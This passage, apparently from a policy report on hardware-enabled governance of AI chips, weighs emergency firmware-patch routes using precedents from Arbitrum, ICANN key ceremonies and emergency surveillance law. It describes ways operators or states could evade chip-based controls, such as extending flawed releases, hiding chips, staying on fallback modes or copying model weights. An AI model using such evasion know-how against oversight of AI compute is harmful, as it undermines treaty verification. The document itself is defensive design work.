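The emergency route therefore saves time by dropping the vote and the waiting periods, without reducing the number of signatures. For comparison, Offchain Labs' *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* (2026) records an ordinary upgrade that token holders voted on from July 16 to 30, 2026, and that took effect on August 20.

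Token holders elect half the council every 12 months and can limit or abolish its emergency power. The constitution advises against electing more than three members connected to one organisation, because four members could block a vote that needs nine of the 12.

The council has reported on at least four emergency actions:

| Date | Problem | From notice to action | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Two flaws that could stop normal users from transacting | 7 days | About 1 day |
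| October 2025 | A setting that could make the network's computers disagree | 2 hours 7 minutes | 42 minutes |
| April 2026 | Stolen funds held on Arbitrum | Not reported | Not reported |
| May 2026 | A flaw that let anyone cut off voters' power to upgrade the software | 66 hours 26 minutes | 40 minutes |

The signing times for October and May run from the moment the change was ready to the moment it took effect.

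In the 2024 case, the council received the source code and an outside audit three days after the first alert. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) explains that the council had enough signatures by the next evening, then waited three more days so that the operators of the network's computers could update. The operators received the new program without its source code and at first weren't told that it fixed a flaw. The council also had a second action ready to pause the vulnerable feature if attackers worked out the flaw from the program.

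The October action went much faster because the fix changed a single setting. *Security Council Emergency Action* (Arbitrum Security Council, 2025) reports that the organisers set up an emergency call 22 minutes after the alert, and that 11 of the 12 members were available to join. That is 92%, close to the 0.9 assumed above, though one Monday call is very little data.

Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a fix that added one check to reject one specific message. Signing took about 1% of the total time in that case, in May 2026. The council had some time to spare because any attack would have had to wait in a seven-day queue, where the council could cancel it. Still, if preparing a fix takes more than two days, cutting the signing time from 12 hours to one makes little difference.

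The April action is the most troubling precedent. On April 20, 2026, the council froze 30,766 units of ether, Ethereum's currency, that a thief had taken from a project called Kelp DAO. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) put their value at about $71 million. (The council's own post dates the freeze to the evening of April 21, but The Block had already reported it early that morning.)

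The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council temporarily added a function that could impersonate the sender of a transaction, used it to move the thief's money, and then restored the original code. This did not fix a flaw in Arbitrum. Most replies on Arbitrum's forum were positive about the result, but several people asked what stopped the council from using the same power in a less clear case, and one complained that the council had no published criteria.

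The constitution restricts emergency actions to a "true security emergency", but the software accepts any change with nine signatures. A chip would likewise accept any update with the required signatures. If the approvers created a committee to sign fixes, its members could also sign an update that shut down a sanctioned country's data centres, and might have popular support for doing so.

Arbitrum is an optimistic comparison in other ways too. Its council members all want the network to keep working, whereas an approver may benefit from a flaw in a rival's chips. An Arbitrum upgrade takes effect for everyone at once. The council can also reverse some kinds of damage, as it could have done with the May flaw, but nobody can reverse the theft of a model's weights. Voters can replace a council member who never answers, but the parties to a treaty can't easily replace a major state.

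The Arbitrum Foundation notes that Gauntlet, a company represented on Arbitrum's security council, also serves on the security councils of two other blockchain projects, Scroll and Polygon. A flaw shared by all three projects would leave the same people handling several emergencies at once. Governments with only a few firmware experts could face the same problem if two chip vendors needed fixes in the same week.

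### Pre-approved classes of change

The fixes of October 2025 and May 2026 were small enough for the council to check without an outside audit. An oversight body could agree in advance on classes of similar fixes that need only a short review, such as changing one number or rejecting one more kind of input. This would mostly save review time, because the approvers would still sign each release. The written definition of each class should be narrow enough for software to check whether a fix qualifies, for example by confirming that the new code differs from the old only by refusing some requests the old code accepted.

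Small changes can still be harmful. A new check that rejects an attacker's message might also reject a rival's legitimate workload, and a single altered number could halve a chip's speed. During the short review, reviewers should therefore run ordinary workloads on both the old and new releases and compare the results and speed.

For settings, the approvers could sign a range of allowed values in advance. The vendor could then change a setting immediately, and the chip would check that the new value was in range. The approvers would not need to sign anything during an emergency, but they would have to assume that somebody will eventually use the most harmful value they allowed.

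The approvers could also sign complete releases in advance. One might switch off the link between GPUs, and another sharing between customers. The oversight body would keep these in reserve and publish one if attackers found a flaw in the feature it disables. Each reserve release would have to match the latest firmware, or it would bring back old flaws and the anti-rollback counter might reject it. The approvers would therefore have to sign a new set with every routine release. A leaked reserve release could also let somebody disable a feature at a bad time.

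The actual fix for an unknown flaw can't be signed in advance, because the signature depends on every byte of the release.

### The internet root zone's key ceremonies

The longest-running public example of signing in advance comes from the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers they receive, and those signatures ultimately depend on one key for the root zone, the system's top level. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key, and its IANA staff keep copies in secure facilities in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

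About every three months, IANA holds a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the material needed for a later quarter. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) records that the ceremony of February 11, 2026, covered the second quarter. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers", trusted people with no ties to ICANN or Verisign, the company that signs the root zone day to day. Each officer keeps the key to a safe deposit box that holds a credential for unlocking the signing device.

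These ceremonies are deliberately slow. The policy requires only that IANA be able to hold one with 30 days' notice, and Foley (2026), who manages the keys at IANA, announced the August 12 ceremony on March 31, more than four months ahead.

In February 2020, a mechanical fault delayed the 40th root key signing key (KSK) ceremony. The day before it was due, staff doing routine maintenance found that a mechanism protecting the safes was not working properly. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported that internet users would notice nothing and that the ceremony could move to the Virginia site if necessary. Repair work began on February 14. By the next day, staff had opened the safe, and *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) set a new start time of midnight UTC, about three days late.

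The 41st ceremony had a more serious problem, because COVID-19 travel restrictions affected nearly all the crypto officers at once and prevented a normal ceremony. If seven officers were each available independently with probability 0.9, fewer than three would be available about once in 5,700 attempts. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* acknowledges that spreading the officers around the world, which was meant to reduce risk, now made the ceremony harder to hold.

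ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options, with a named decision-maker for each step down:

| Option | Moving to the next option | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ceremony in Virginia on April 23 | If confidence in that date is low | President of the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA |
| Only people based in the US | If it can't happen by May 8 | President of ICANN |
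| Only staff and contractors near Los Angeles | If it can't happen by June 19 | ICANN's board |
| Stop signing the root zone | Last resort | None |

ICANN used the third option on April 23, 2020. Seven people met in El Segundo while the officers watched remotely. The officers for that site lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States, according to the industry news site Domain Incite, and four of them had mailed in their keys. The staff signed nine months of material instead of three so nobody would have to meet again that year.

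When Davies presented the plan to a mailing list in March, Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials without the officers present would destroy confidence in the whole arrangement. ICANN also listed loss of trust as a risk and tried to limit it with an outside auditor, a public video stream and a way for remote viewers to object.

IANA has since kept a standing procedure for such cases. If the officers can't attend and there is no time to reschedule, the *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) calls for staff to film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes. Staff then sign what is needed and hold another ceremony once the officers can return. The smartcards inside the boxes are easy to unlock because IANA's published policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344.

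The officers therefore make secret misuse of the key very difficult, but they have no real veto. The procedure has steps for officers who are unavailable but none for officers who refuse, and their boxes can be drilled open in either case. A government would be unlikely to accept an oversight body that could drill open its box and sign on its behalf, though it might accept mailing its key to a deputy it had chosen.

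The two systems also differ in how long they can safely wait. If IANA lost the root key, the existing signatures would last at least another 33 days, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025). The plan allows 48 hours to publish a temporary replacement and 90 days to hold a formal ceremony. Those 33 days are safe because the old signatures remain valid. A governed chip can also keep running its old release, but during an attack that release contains the flaw being exploited.

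The signatures also cover different content. The root key may sign only a short list of other keys, which the officers can check in the room and IANA can prepare months ahead. ICANN's ordered list of options would still suit an AI treaty well, because it gave each step a date and a person who could decide. But ICANN's board approved it only a week before the ceremony, which would be much too late for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

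### Approval by silence

The last kind of fast track lets a fix go ahead unless an approver objects within a set time. Similarly, at ENS DAO, which governs a naming service on Ethereum, four of the eight Security Council members can cancel a malicious proposal during a waiting period, but the council can't propose or amend anything.

A chip won't accept a patch without a signature, so treating an approver's silence as consent requires a way to sign automatically. Each approver could leave a key in a sealed device at the oversight body, programmed to sign after 12 hours unless the approver objects. The treaty would have to specify when the 12 hours start, what counts as an objection, and how many objections stop the release. Every approver keeps its veto if one objection is enough, while requiring two would resemble a four-of-five threshold.

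Governments may find it easier to stay silent than to sign, because no official has to endorse a rival country's firmware. But approval by silence is slower when everyone cooperates, because the fix always waits the full 12 hours. Arbitrum's council, by comparison, has signed in 40 minutes. The device could avoid that delay by letting approvers sign early.

The danger of approval by silence is that an absent approver counts as a supporter. Suppose one approver's examiner finds a back door, and that approver has a 10% chance of being unreachable before the deadline. The bad release would go through 10% of the time, whereas the absence would block it if every approver had to sign. In a shared outage, the release could go through before any government had a chance to object, so an attacker would have a reason to cause an outage.

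A chip should count the approver's silence as consent only after the approver has acknowledged receiving the fix and the review. A duty officer can acknowledge a message without political clearance, so this should take minutes. If an outage also stops the acknowledgements, the chips will stay on the flawed release unless they can accept the vendor's signature alone.

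## Letting the vendor sign alone for a limited time

A vendor-only release would let the chips run a fix for a limited time on the vendor's signature alone. During that time, the oversight body would decide whether to ratify the fix, meaning approve it after its release. This route is meant for emergencies in which the fast tracks fail, for example because an outage cuts off most of the signing officers. None of the three flexHEG reports describes a vendor-only release, so the time limits below are assumptions.

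### The procedure

1. The vendor submits its tested fix to the fast track. It may sign alone if the countersignature hasn't arrived after 24 hours and both duty officers have declared an emergency. If it can't reach either officer, it may go ahead but must record its attempts.
2. The vendor signs with a separate emergency key, which takes three of its own five keyholders.
3. At the moment of signing, the vendor sends every approver the release's digest, a list of the affected chips and its reason for acting. The source code and the flaw report go to the oversight body's secured premises, where examiners start work at once.
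4. The vendor enters the digest, the time of signing and the expiry date in a public log, without describing the flaw.
5. Chips accept the release until 14 days after the signing.
6. The approvers have seven days to ratify or refuse. To ratify, they publish a countersignature on the same release. Operators load that small file, and the chip lifts the time limit.
7. If the approvers refuse, they publish their reasons. The remaining seven days are for the vendor to correct the release, the approvers to countersign it and the operators to install it.

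Ratifying a release doesn't require reinstalling it if the signatures are stored outside the part of the release they cover, as they are in Caliptra. The boot code would let a release with both signatures run for its normal lifetime, and one with only the emergency signature run for 14 days.

Carmakers already arrange their signing keys in layers. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the security modules in cars, describes a root key that authorises intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. A chip vendor could use one intermediate key for routine releases and another for emergencies. The key would determine which rules the chip applies, so the chip wouldn't have to rely on a label on the patch. The approvers could also revoke the emergency key without interrupting routine patches. But revoking it would achieve little if the vendor's root key alone could authorise a replacement, so any new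 emergency key should need a countersignature.

### Which limits the chip can enforce

| Limit | What the chip can do | What rests on promises |
|---|---|---|
| Separate key | Apply the emergency rules to anything signed with it | The vendor guards the key |
| Fixed lifetime | Refuse the release after 14 days, given a trustworthy clock | Nothing, if the clock works |
| No change to the approvers' keys | Block writes to the memory that holds them | Nothing, if the block works |
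| Public log entry | Demand a receipt signed by the log's operator | Somebody reads the log |
| Notice to all approvers | Very little | The vendor sends it on time and in full |
| Genuine emergency, and a release that only fixes the flaw | Nothing | The vendor is honest until the examiners have checked |
| Ratification deadline | Notice that no countersignature has arrived | The approvers judge the release on its merits |

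The chip could require a signed receipt from every approver as proof that they were notified, but then any approver could block the fix by not answering. A log receipt is safer because the log's operator only confirms publication and has no say over the content. There should still be several independent logs, and the chip should accept a receipt from any one of them, so that one broken server can't hold up a fix.

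A malicious release could outlast its 14 days by never restarting the chip, because boot code checks a release only when the chip starts. The chip therefore needs a timer that firmware can't alter and that forces a restart on the expiry date. Firmware must also be unable to alter the approvers' public keys. Otherwise, a vendor-only release could replace them with the vendor's own keys, which would let the vendor ratify its own releases.

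### A clock the chip can trust

A chip can't check whether a release has expired unless it has the correct date. It could read the date from the host computer, but the operator controls the host and could keep setting the date back.

Petrie and Aarne suggest either a secure real-time clock or a count of the chip's own clock cycles. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) develops the cycle count for a licensing scheme in which a chip halts once it has used up the cycles its licence allows. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or 6.8 days of running at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second. At that rate, a 14-day lifetime would be about 2.1 × 10^15 cycles.

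Cycles measure running time, however, so a chip that runs half the time would take 28 days to use up a 14-day limit. An operator could also save a vendor-only release until after the approvers had refused it, then run it a year later for 14 days. Petrie and Aarne recognise that operators could save up running time and suggest requiring usage reports, but the limit would then depend partly on honest reporting.

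The count also has to survive a power cut, or the operator could get another 14 days by switching the chip off and on. In Petrie's design, the chip permanently records which licences it has used, and it loses any unused allowance when it powers down. Fuses could hold the record, though Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If the chip burned one bit to start each day's allowance, and had to start the next one whenever it restarted, a vendor-only release would use up to 14 bits. A chip with 100 spare bits could then run seven such releases over its life.

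For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie proposes that the chip generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. An oversight body could add the date to its reply, and the random number would stop the operator from reusing an old reply. The chip would then need a reply every time it restarted, possibly during an outage. Each approver could run its own time service, and the chip could accept a date signed by any two of them, so that no single government could keep the chip's clock behind the real date.

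A protected clock with its own battery is better for new chips. For chips already in data centres, a fixed lifetime may be impractical. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 has secure memory for its anti-rollback counter, but it is unclear how much of that memory is free.

### Lifetimes and extensions in the flexHEG design

Aarne and Petrie propose lifetimes of about three months normally and one month for the first firmware, for routine releases as well as emergency patches. Each release specifies its own lifetime, which a clock on the device tracks. Lifetimes could grow as the code became more stable, unless AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

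If a flaw turns up at a random point in a release's three-month lifetime, an operator can keep running that release for another 45 days on average, or about 15 days if the lifetime is one month. But one-month lifetimes require 12 rounds of signatures a year instead of four, and in each round the approvers could miss the deadline and lock every chip.

Extending the current release would prevent that. Aarne and Petrie mention requiring a majority of approvers to extend a release, but say that even one signature could be enough. For a vendor-only release, one signature would be too few, because the vendor's home government could keep renewing the release alone. Three of five approvers seems a sensible minimum.

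Extensions also make a new kind of cheating possible. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter release, and one of them secretly signs an extension of the old release for some of its own data centres. The chips there can't detect that a newer release exists, so they keep running under the old rules. If the new release was an emergency fix, the old one still has the flaw. A state whose operators were using that flaw to escape the treaty's limits would have a strong reason to extend the old release.

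Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, which the approvers could combine:

- Require more approvers to sign an extension. If there are only three approvers, a majority is two, and any two could refuse to extend until the third met their demands.
- Have each chip attest to the release it is running, with anti-rollback to stop it from going back afterwards. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them at a secret site.
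- Keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and won't sign two releases with conflicting lifetimes. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Requiring signatures from three of five approvers, along with attestation, would solve most of the problem. The missing chips would still be a problem, but inspectors would have to look for them under any version of the treaty.

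Petrie and Aarne also describe licences that specify the oldest release a chip may run. The approvers could retire a flawed release by naming a newer one in the next licence, without waiting for the flawed release to expire. If licences last three months, an operator could still ignore the fix for up to that long. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but mean more work for operators, especially at sites with no outside connection. Such sites could receive licences through data diodes, devices that pass data in only one direction, so nothing could leak out by the same path.

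### When ratification fails or comes late

A chip can do four things when a vendor-only release expires without a countersignature. The costs below assume 100,000 governed chips, each worth $2 an hour to its operator, and a restricted mode that preserves 30% of that value.

| What the chip does | Computing lost per day | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the flawed release | None | Attackers can use the flaw again |
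| Stops | $4.8 million | A dispute between governments shuts down data centres |
| Drops to a restricted mode | $3.4 million | The restricted mode may have flaws of its own |
| Continues on an extension | None | The chips go on running code that the approvers haven't accepted |

**Returning to the flawed release** is the worst of these for security. The original attackers know the flaw, and everyone else has had two weeks to find it by studying the published fix. Anti-rollback can prevent this if the vendor gives the fix a higher security version number and the chip advances its counter when it installs the fix. Scher and Thiergart call this protection critical for any firmware-based rules that are meant to change over time. If the counter did not advance until ratification, anyone who controlled the host could reinstall the flawed release, which still has two valid signatures.

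The counter can't go back, though, so if the approvers refuse the fix because they have found a back door, the chips may have no release left that they can run. A hostile vendor could deliberately issue a vendor-only release and let it lapse, shutting down every foreign chip that had installed it. To reduce this risk, the boot code could let a vendor-only release advance the counter by only one step, and the approvers could keep a countersigned reserve release ready with that next number. A reserve release that switched off the vulnerable feature would keep much of the ordinary work running.

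If the time limit expires without a countersignature, stopping the chips is the simplest rule to build and the hardest to misuse for cheating. It also pressures the approvers to settle, but an approver with few governed chips loses little by holding out. Aarne and Petrie consider treating chips used for AI research differently from chips that run finished models, particularly in critical systems. A treaty could stop only the research chips and switch the others to a restricted mode.

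The flexHEG reports call the **restricted mode** a baseline ruleset. Aarne and Petrie give two examples of what it might allow: any computation on a small cluster with limited network bandwidth, and particular workloads the authorities have permanently approved, such as running a model they consider safe. Existing services could then continue while large training runs stopped.

Operators might get round the size limit by building a large system from several smaller models that hardly communicate. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse as its parts get smaller, so a limit could still work if the approvers account for this when setting it. The permitted speed is also hard to choose, because too high a speed makes the treaty's limits ineffective and too low a speed is almost the same as stopping. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline ruleset would be very difficult to build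 into early versions of the technology.

A more serious problem with a permanent fallback is that no later update could force a repair. States would value the fallback because no update could take it away, but Petrie and Aarne warn that, for the same reason, patching it would depend on users' cooperation. An operator that benefited from a flaw in the fallback would have no reason to cooperate. It could let its current release expire on purpose and stay on the fallback. An outside attacker might get the same result by blocking updates until the chip dropped to the fallback.

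The approvers could avoid this by allowing the fallback to be replaced if all of them sign. A country with its own seat would keep most of its protection, since it could veto a harmful replacement. Users in countries without a seat would have to trust the countries that had one.

An extension is more appropriate when the approvers' decision is late than when they have refused to sign. If an outage or a dispute has delayed ratification, three of the five approvers could give the release another 14 days, and the chips would stay patched. If an examiner has reported a back door, the approvers should grant no extension until examiners from other countries have tested the claim. The treaty has to specify when the approvers may sign an extension, because the chips can detect only whether one has arrived.

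### Emergency surveillance orders as a precedent

Some governments already let officials act first and seek approval afterwards. Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government normally needs an order from a special court before it taps the communications of a suspected foreign agent. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the surveillance alone, under conditions set out in the text on govinfo, the US government's publications site:

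- The Attorney General must reasonably determine that there is an emergency and that the facts would justify an ordinary order.
- The Attorney General must inform a judge at the time of the authorisation and apply for an order as soon as practicable, within seven days at most.
- Without an order, the surveillance must end when it has produced the information sought, when the court refuses the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first.
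- If no order follows, the government can't use the results as evidence in any court or other official proceeding. It also can't use or disclose what it learned about a US person without that person's consent, unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves.

Congress has lengthened the deadline twice, from 24 hours in the original 1978 law to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Nobody could lengthen a limit in a chip's unalterable boot code, but the approvers also couldn't correct a limit they had set badly.

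Use of the emergency power jumped after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Earlier attorneys general had authorised 47 emergency searches in 20 years, or about two a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*. By early 2003, John Ashcroft had approved more than 170 emergency warrants since the attacks, or roughly ten a month, according to Fox News' *Attorney General Gives FISA Court a Workout*. The yearly public report doesn't show what has happened since, because the reporting rules, also on govinfo, combine the targets of court orders with those of emergency authorisations and round the total to the nearest 500. A public log of every vendor-only release would let anyone count how often vendors sign alone.

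In Britain, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets ministers issue an urgent interception warrant without first getting the usual approval from a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who checks such warrants. As passed, the Act gave the commissioner until the third working day after the warrant was issued to decide whether to approve it. Under the Act's part on *Lawful interception of communications*, a refused warrant lapses and cannot be renewed. The interception must then stop as soon as reasonably practicable, and the commissioner can order that the collected material be destroyed.

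In 2024, 264 of 3,058 targeted interception warrants were urgent (9%), as were 565 of 3,028 warrants for hacking into devices (19%). These figures come from the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) by IPCO, which oversees the system. The commissioners refused nine of about 6,100 applications for the two types of warrant, but the report doesn't give the number that were urgent. They also asked for more information in 93 cases across all the powers they oversee, so the refusals alone understate how closely they review applications. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) counted about 80 urgent warrants out of 3,059 (under 3%), but the comparison is rough because an older law with different rules applied then.

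Immediate notice, a fixed end date and an automatic stop after a refusal would work for firmware too, but the penalty of barring evidence would not. Barring evidence takes away much of what the government gained from improper surveillance, whereas no ruling can recover a copied AI model. A treaty would need other deterrents, such as suspending the vendor's emergency key after a refusal and inspecting the chips that ran the release. It would also need rival governments to approve one another's emergency measures, while in both surveillance systems the judge and the official serve the same state.

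### The case against a vendor-only route

A state that distrusts the vendor's home government would join the treaty largely to stop that vendor from changing the chips alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists preventing the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware as one of the problems of untrusted hardware. Letting the vendor sign alone would restore that authority and rely on a time limit to reduce the damage from abuse.

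The time limit does almost nothing to prevent theft. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Petrie and Aarne put the capacity of a modern network card at 800 gigabits a second, which is enough to copy the model in ten seconds. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying it takes a little over two hours. A malicious release could also copy the chip's attestation keys, if firmware can read them, and whoever held those keys could forge reports long after the release had expired.

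The vendor's government could also cheat by asking the vendor for a release that removes the limits on training and installing it only on chips in its own country. If we assume 200,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would complete about 10^26 operations in 14 days. Petrie and Aarne use that number as an example of a limit on a single workload. The other approvers would find out within days, but the training might be well advanced by then.

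Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They expect that some states may be suspicious enough to accept only a new security design that those states helped create. Such a state seems very unlikely to let a foreign vendor sign alone, even for 14 days.

Opponents can add that the route would rarely be needed. On the assumptions used earlier, four of five approvers would sign within 24 hours 99.9% of the time, so the emergency key would save time in about one case in a thousand. But the key would always be a target for theft.

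### The case for one

That 99.9% doesn't account for a dispute in which two approvers stop signing. Attackers could then exploit the flaw for as long as the dispute lasted. A serious firmware flaw lets them do what opponents fear the vendor would do, including copying models and switching off the treaty's limits. Refusing a vendor-only fix to prevent possible misuse by the vendor would leave those powers with attackers who are already using them.

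Others could also see what the vendor had done, because its signature would be on the release, the digest would be in the log, and examiners from several countries would be reading the source code within hours. A vendor that wanted to plant a back door would probably do better to hide it in a large routine release, where a reviewer might miss it and the release would be countersigned.

Nobody would have to install a vendor-only release, either. A distrustful state could tell its data centres to rely on stopgaps until the approvers had ratified the fix. It could make this binding by burning a fuse on its own chips that permanently disables the emergency key. This answers the fear of theft and sabotage well, but it doesn't prevent cheating in the vendor's home country, where the chips would still accept the key.

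A shorter lifetime would limit that cheating. In three days instead of 14, the same 200,000 chips could complete only about 2 × 10^25 operations. Three days is enough for an 11-hour review and a day of collecting signatures. If two approvers were refusing to sign, any three others could extend the release. However, an outage lasting more than three days would stop the patched chips or drop them to a restricted mode.

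The need for this route also depends on the hardware. With a separate guarantee processor, the approvers would only have to deal quickly with flaws in a small, open program they already knew well, and could probably do without a vendor-only route. The route would be most useful on today's GPUs, where every fix to the System Processor's firmware would need a countersignature. But that firmware could remove the treaty's limits, so a vendor that misused the route would also do the most harm there.

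## Installing the fix, and total exposure under each route

A signed fix protects a chip only once the chip is running it. The operator first has to receive the release, clear work off the machines, install the fix and restart them. This can take much longer than collecting signatures, in which case a faster signing route makes less difference.

### Getting the release to the operator

Many operators get firmware from the company that built their servers, not from the chip vendor. Dell's *PowerEdge* guidance on GPU firmware directs server owners to Dell's support site, and Dell puts NVIDIA's H100 firmware into its own update packages. This extra step can delay a fix even after the approvers have signed it.

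Dell's release dates for NVIDIA driver fixes show how long such a delay can be, though only for desktops and laptops. Dell's *DSA-2026-015* (2026) covers three flaws from NVIDIA's January 2026 bulletin and lists release dates from January 12 to March 26, depending on the model. Two Alienware laptops got their driver on March 12, at least 40 days after the bulletin. Their owners could usually have installed NVIDIA's own driver in the meantime, but a server operator may have no such alternative for firmware.

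Repackaging doesn't invalidate the signatures if the server maker leaves the signed file unchanged. The treaty could therefore require server makers to prepare their packages during the review, using the encrypted copy the vendor sends out in advance, and to publish them within hours of the countersignature.

### Updating one server

For an eight-GPU DGX H100, NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* gives a procedure that, for the GPU tray alone, comes down to this:

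1. Stop all GPU activity, including the command that operators use to monitor the GPUs.
2. Send the package to the baseboard management controller, which updates the tray's components in parallel.
3. Check that the background copying has finished, then restart the server.
4. Compare the installed versions with those in the package.

The second step takes about 12.5 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1* release notes. Other parts of the server take longer:

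| Part | NVIDIA's approximate update time |
|---|---|
| GPU tray, DGX H100/H200, version 25.10.1 | 12.5 minutes |
| GPU tray, DGX H100/H200, version 26.07.2 | 11 minutes |
| GPU tray, DGX B200, version 26.03.1 | 10.5 minutes |
| CPU tray, DGX H100/H200, version 26.07.2 | 69 minutes in parallel, 85 in sequence |
| Network adapters, DGX H100/H200 | 30 minutes |

The B200 figure comes from NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*. None of these times includes waiting for jobs to finish.

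Some components also need more than an ordinary restart. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* requires operators to cut the power completely after updating the security chips that check other components' firmware. On the DGX H100, this means disconnecting every power supply for five to six minutes. Without remotely switched power sockets, somebody has to do this by hand at each server.

NVIDIA ships System Processor firmware with the driver, so the operator updates it by replacing the driver instead of flashing the GPU tray. The operator still has to stop the GPU jobs first.

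A server on old firmware may need two updates. NVIDIA tells operators moving a DGX H100 from its first firmware version to version 24.09.1 to install version 1.1.3 in between or reset the machine to factory settings. On a governed chip, the intermediate release might have expired or lack a countersignature. Emergency fixes should therefore install directly over any release that chips may still be running.

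Testing a server can take far longer than updating its firmware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters with thousands of GPUs, where any server returning from repair must pass a 2- to 2.5-hour stress test of its GPUs, processor and network links. Running the same test after a firmware update would take about 12 times as long as updating the GPU tray.

### Updating a whole fleet

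Operators usually install a fix in stages, because updating every server at once would stop all their services and expose every machine to any fault in the fix. Meta (2024) describes updating its GPU clusters with "maintenance trains", which take a few servers out of use at a time, apply all pending upgrades and return them to use. The trains stop automatically if too much capacity is offline. Meta can also run emergency trains, but it doesn't say how fast they are.

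The size of each batch largely determines the average installation time. This example assumes 12,500 servers with eight chips each, and four hours out of service per server for draining, updating and testing:

| Servers offline at once | Whole fleet finished | Average wait for a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 days | 8.4 days |
| 5% | 3.3 days | 1.8 days |
| 10% | 1.7 days | 0.9 days |

Each server loses four hours whatever the batch size. Larger batches mainly require more spare capacity and make a faulty fix more damaging.

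Installing the fix in small batches suits services that many servers can provide independently. It is awkward for large training jobs, where thousands of servers work in step and removing a few can interrupt them all. But those jobs already stop often. Tom's Hardware reported 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned for maintenance, in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. An operator could try the fix on a few machines, then install it on the whole cluster during the next interruption.

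No operator appears to have published how quickly it installs GPU firmware across its data centres. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest figures, which are for Meta's own network card on hundreds of thousands of hosts. Ordinary maintenance took more than 60 days to update 90% of those hosts and over 120 days to update the last ones. A separate system for targeted upgrades cut the time to reach 90% to about four weeks.

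Meta installed a critical fix for memory corruption on 96% of hosts in five weeks. It could probably have moved faster, because a stopgap had already ended the damage and the rollout had to avoid two scheduled deployment freezes. But these cards are in general-purpose servers, which Meta can drain more easily than a synchronised training cluster.

Gupta and colleagues also explain why the last few machines took so long to update. Several hosts share one removable tray, and the ordinary system skipped the whole tray if any host on it was under repair. This kept 5–10% of the fleet from being updated until the newer system could update hosts separately.

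Operators of air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks, have to bring in each release by hand or through a one-way link. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone responsible for such a site in the financial sector asks whether a fix from the May 2026 bulletin is mandatory there. The site's 11 servers hold 55 GPUs and run five driver versions. Dell had referred the question to NVIDIA, and any update would require offline transfer and change control.

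One post can't show how typical this is, but the question is fair. An attacker needs local access to exploit that flaw, so an isolated site with trusted users may be at little risk. The same site would need a fix much more urgently for a flaw that let operators escape the treaty's limits, because the operator would be the attacker.

### Making operators install it

Under Petrie's proposal, a chip stops working when its operating licence expires, though *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for slowing it down. The US think tank CNAS suggested in 2024 that firmware updates could add an early version of such licences to exported chips.

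To make operators install a fix, the oversight body could name it as the oldest release allowed in every new licence, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, and ask for an attestation before issuing the licence. This should show that the chip is running the fix and has advanced its anti-rollback counter, because a chip can have a new release installed but not yet be running it. Gupta and colleagues ran into the opposite problem at Meta, where monitoring reported only the active firmware, so staff couldn't see which machines had a fix installed and waiting. An attestation that reported both the running and installed versions would show which operators only needed to restart their chips.

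A licence the oversight body has already issued keeps working until it expires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline or in unknown places.

This example assumes that 10,000 of 100,000 chips belong to operators that won't update until they have to. Their licences expire on evenly spread dates, and they hold no spares:

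| Licence length | Average delay | Longest delay | Exposure of the 10,000 chips | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 450,000 chip-days | 4 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 150,000 chip-days | 12 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 35,000 chip-days | 52 |
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 1 day | 5,000 chip-days | 365 |

A chip-day is one chip exposed for one day. Weekly licences look like a reasonable compromise for connected sites, which could automate renewal. Daily licences would avoid few additional chip-days, and even a short failure of the licensing service could then stop the chips. Air-gapped sites may need longer licences, though Petrie notes that their operators could apply by email with a list of device numbers.

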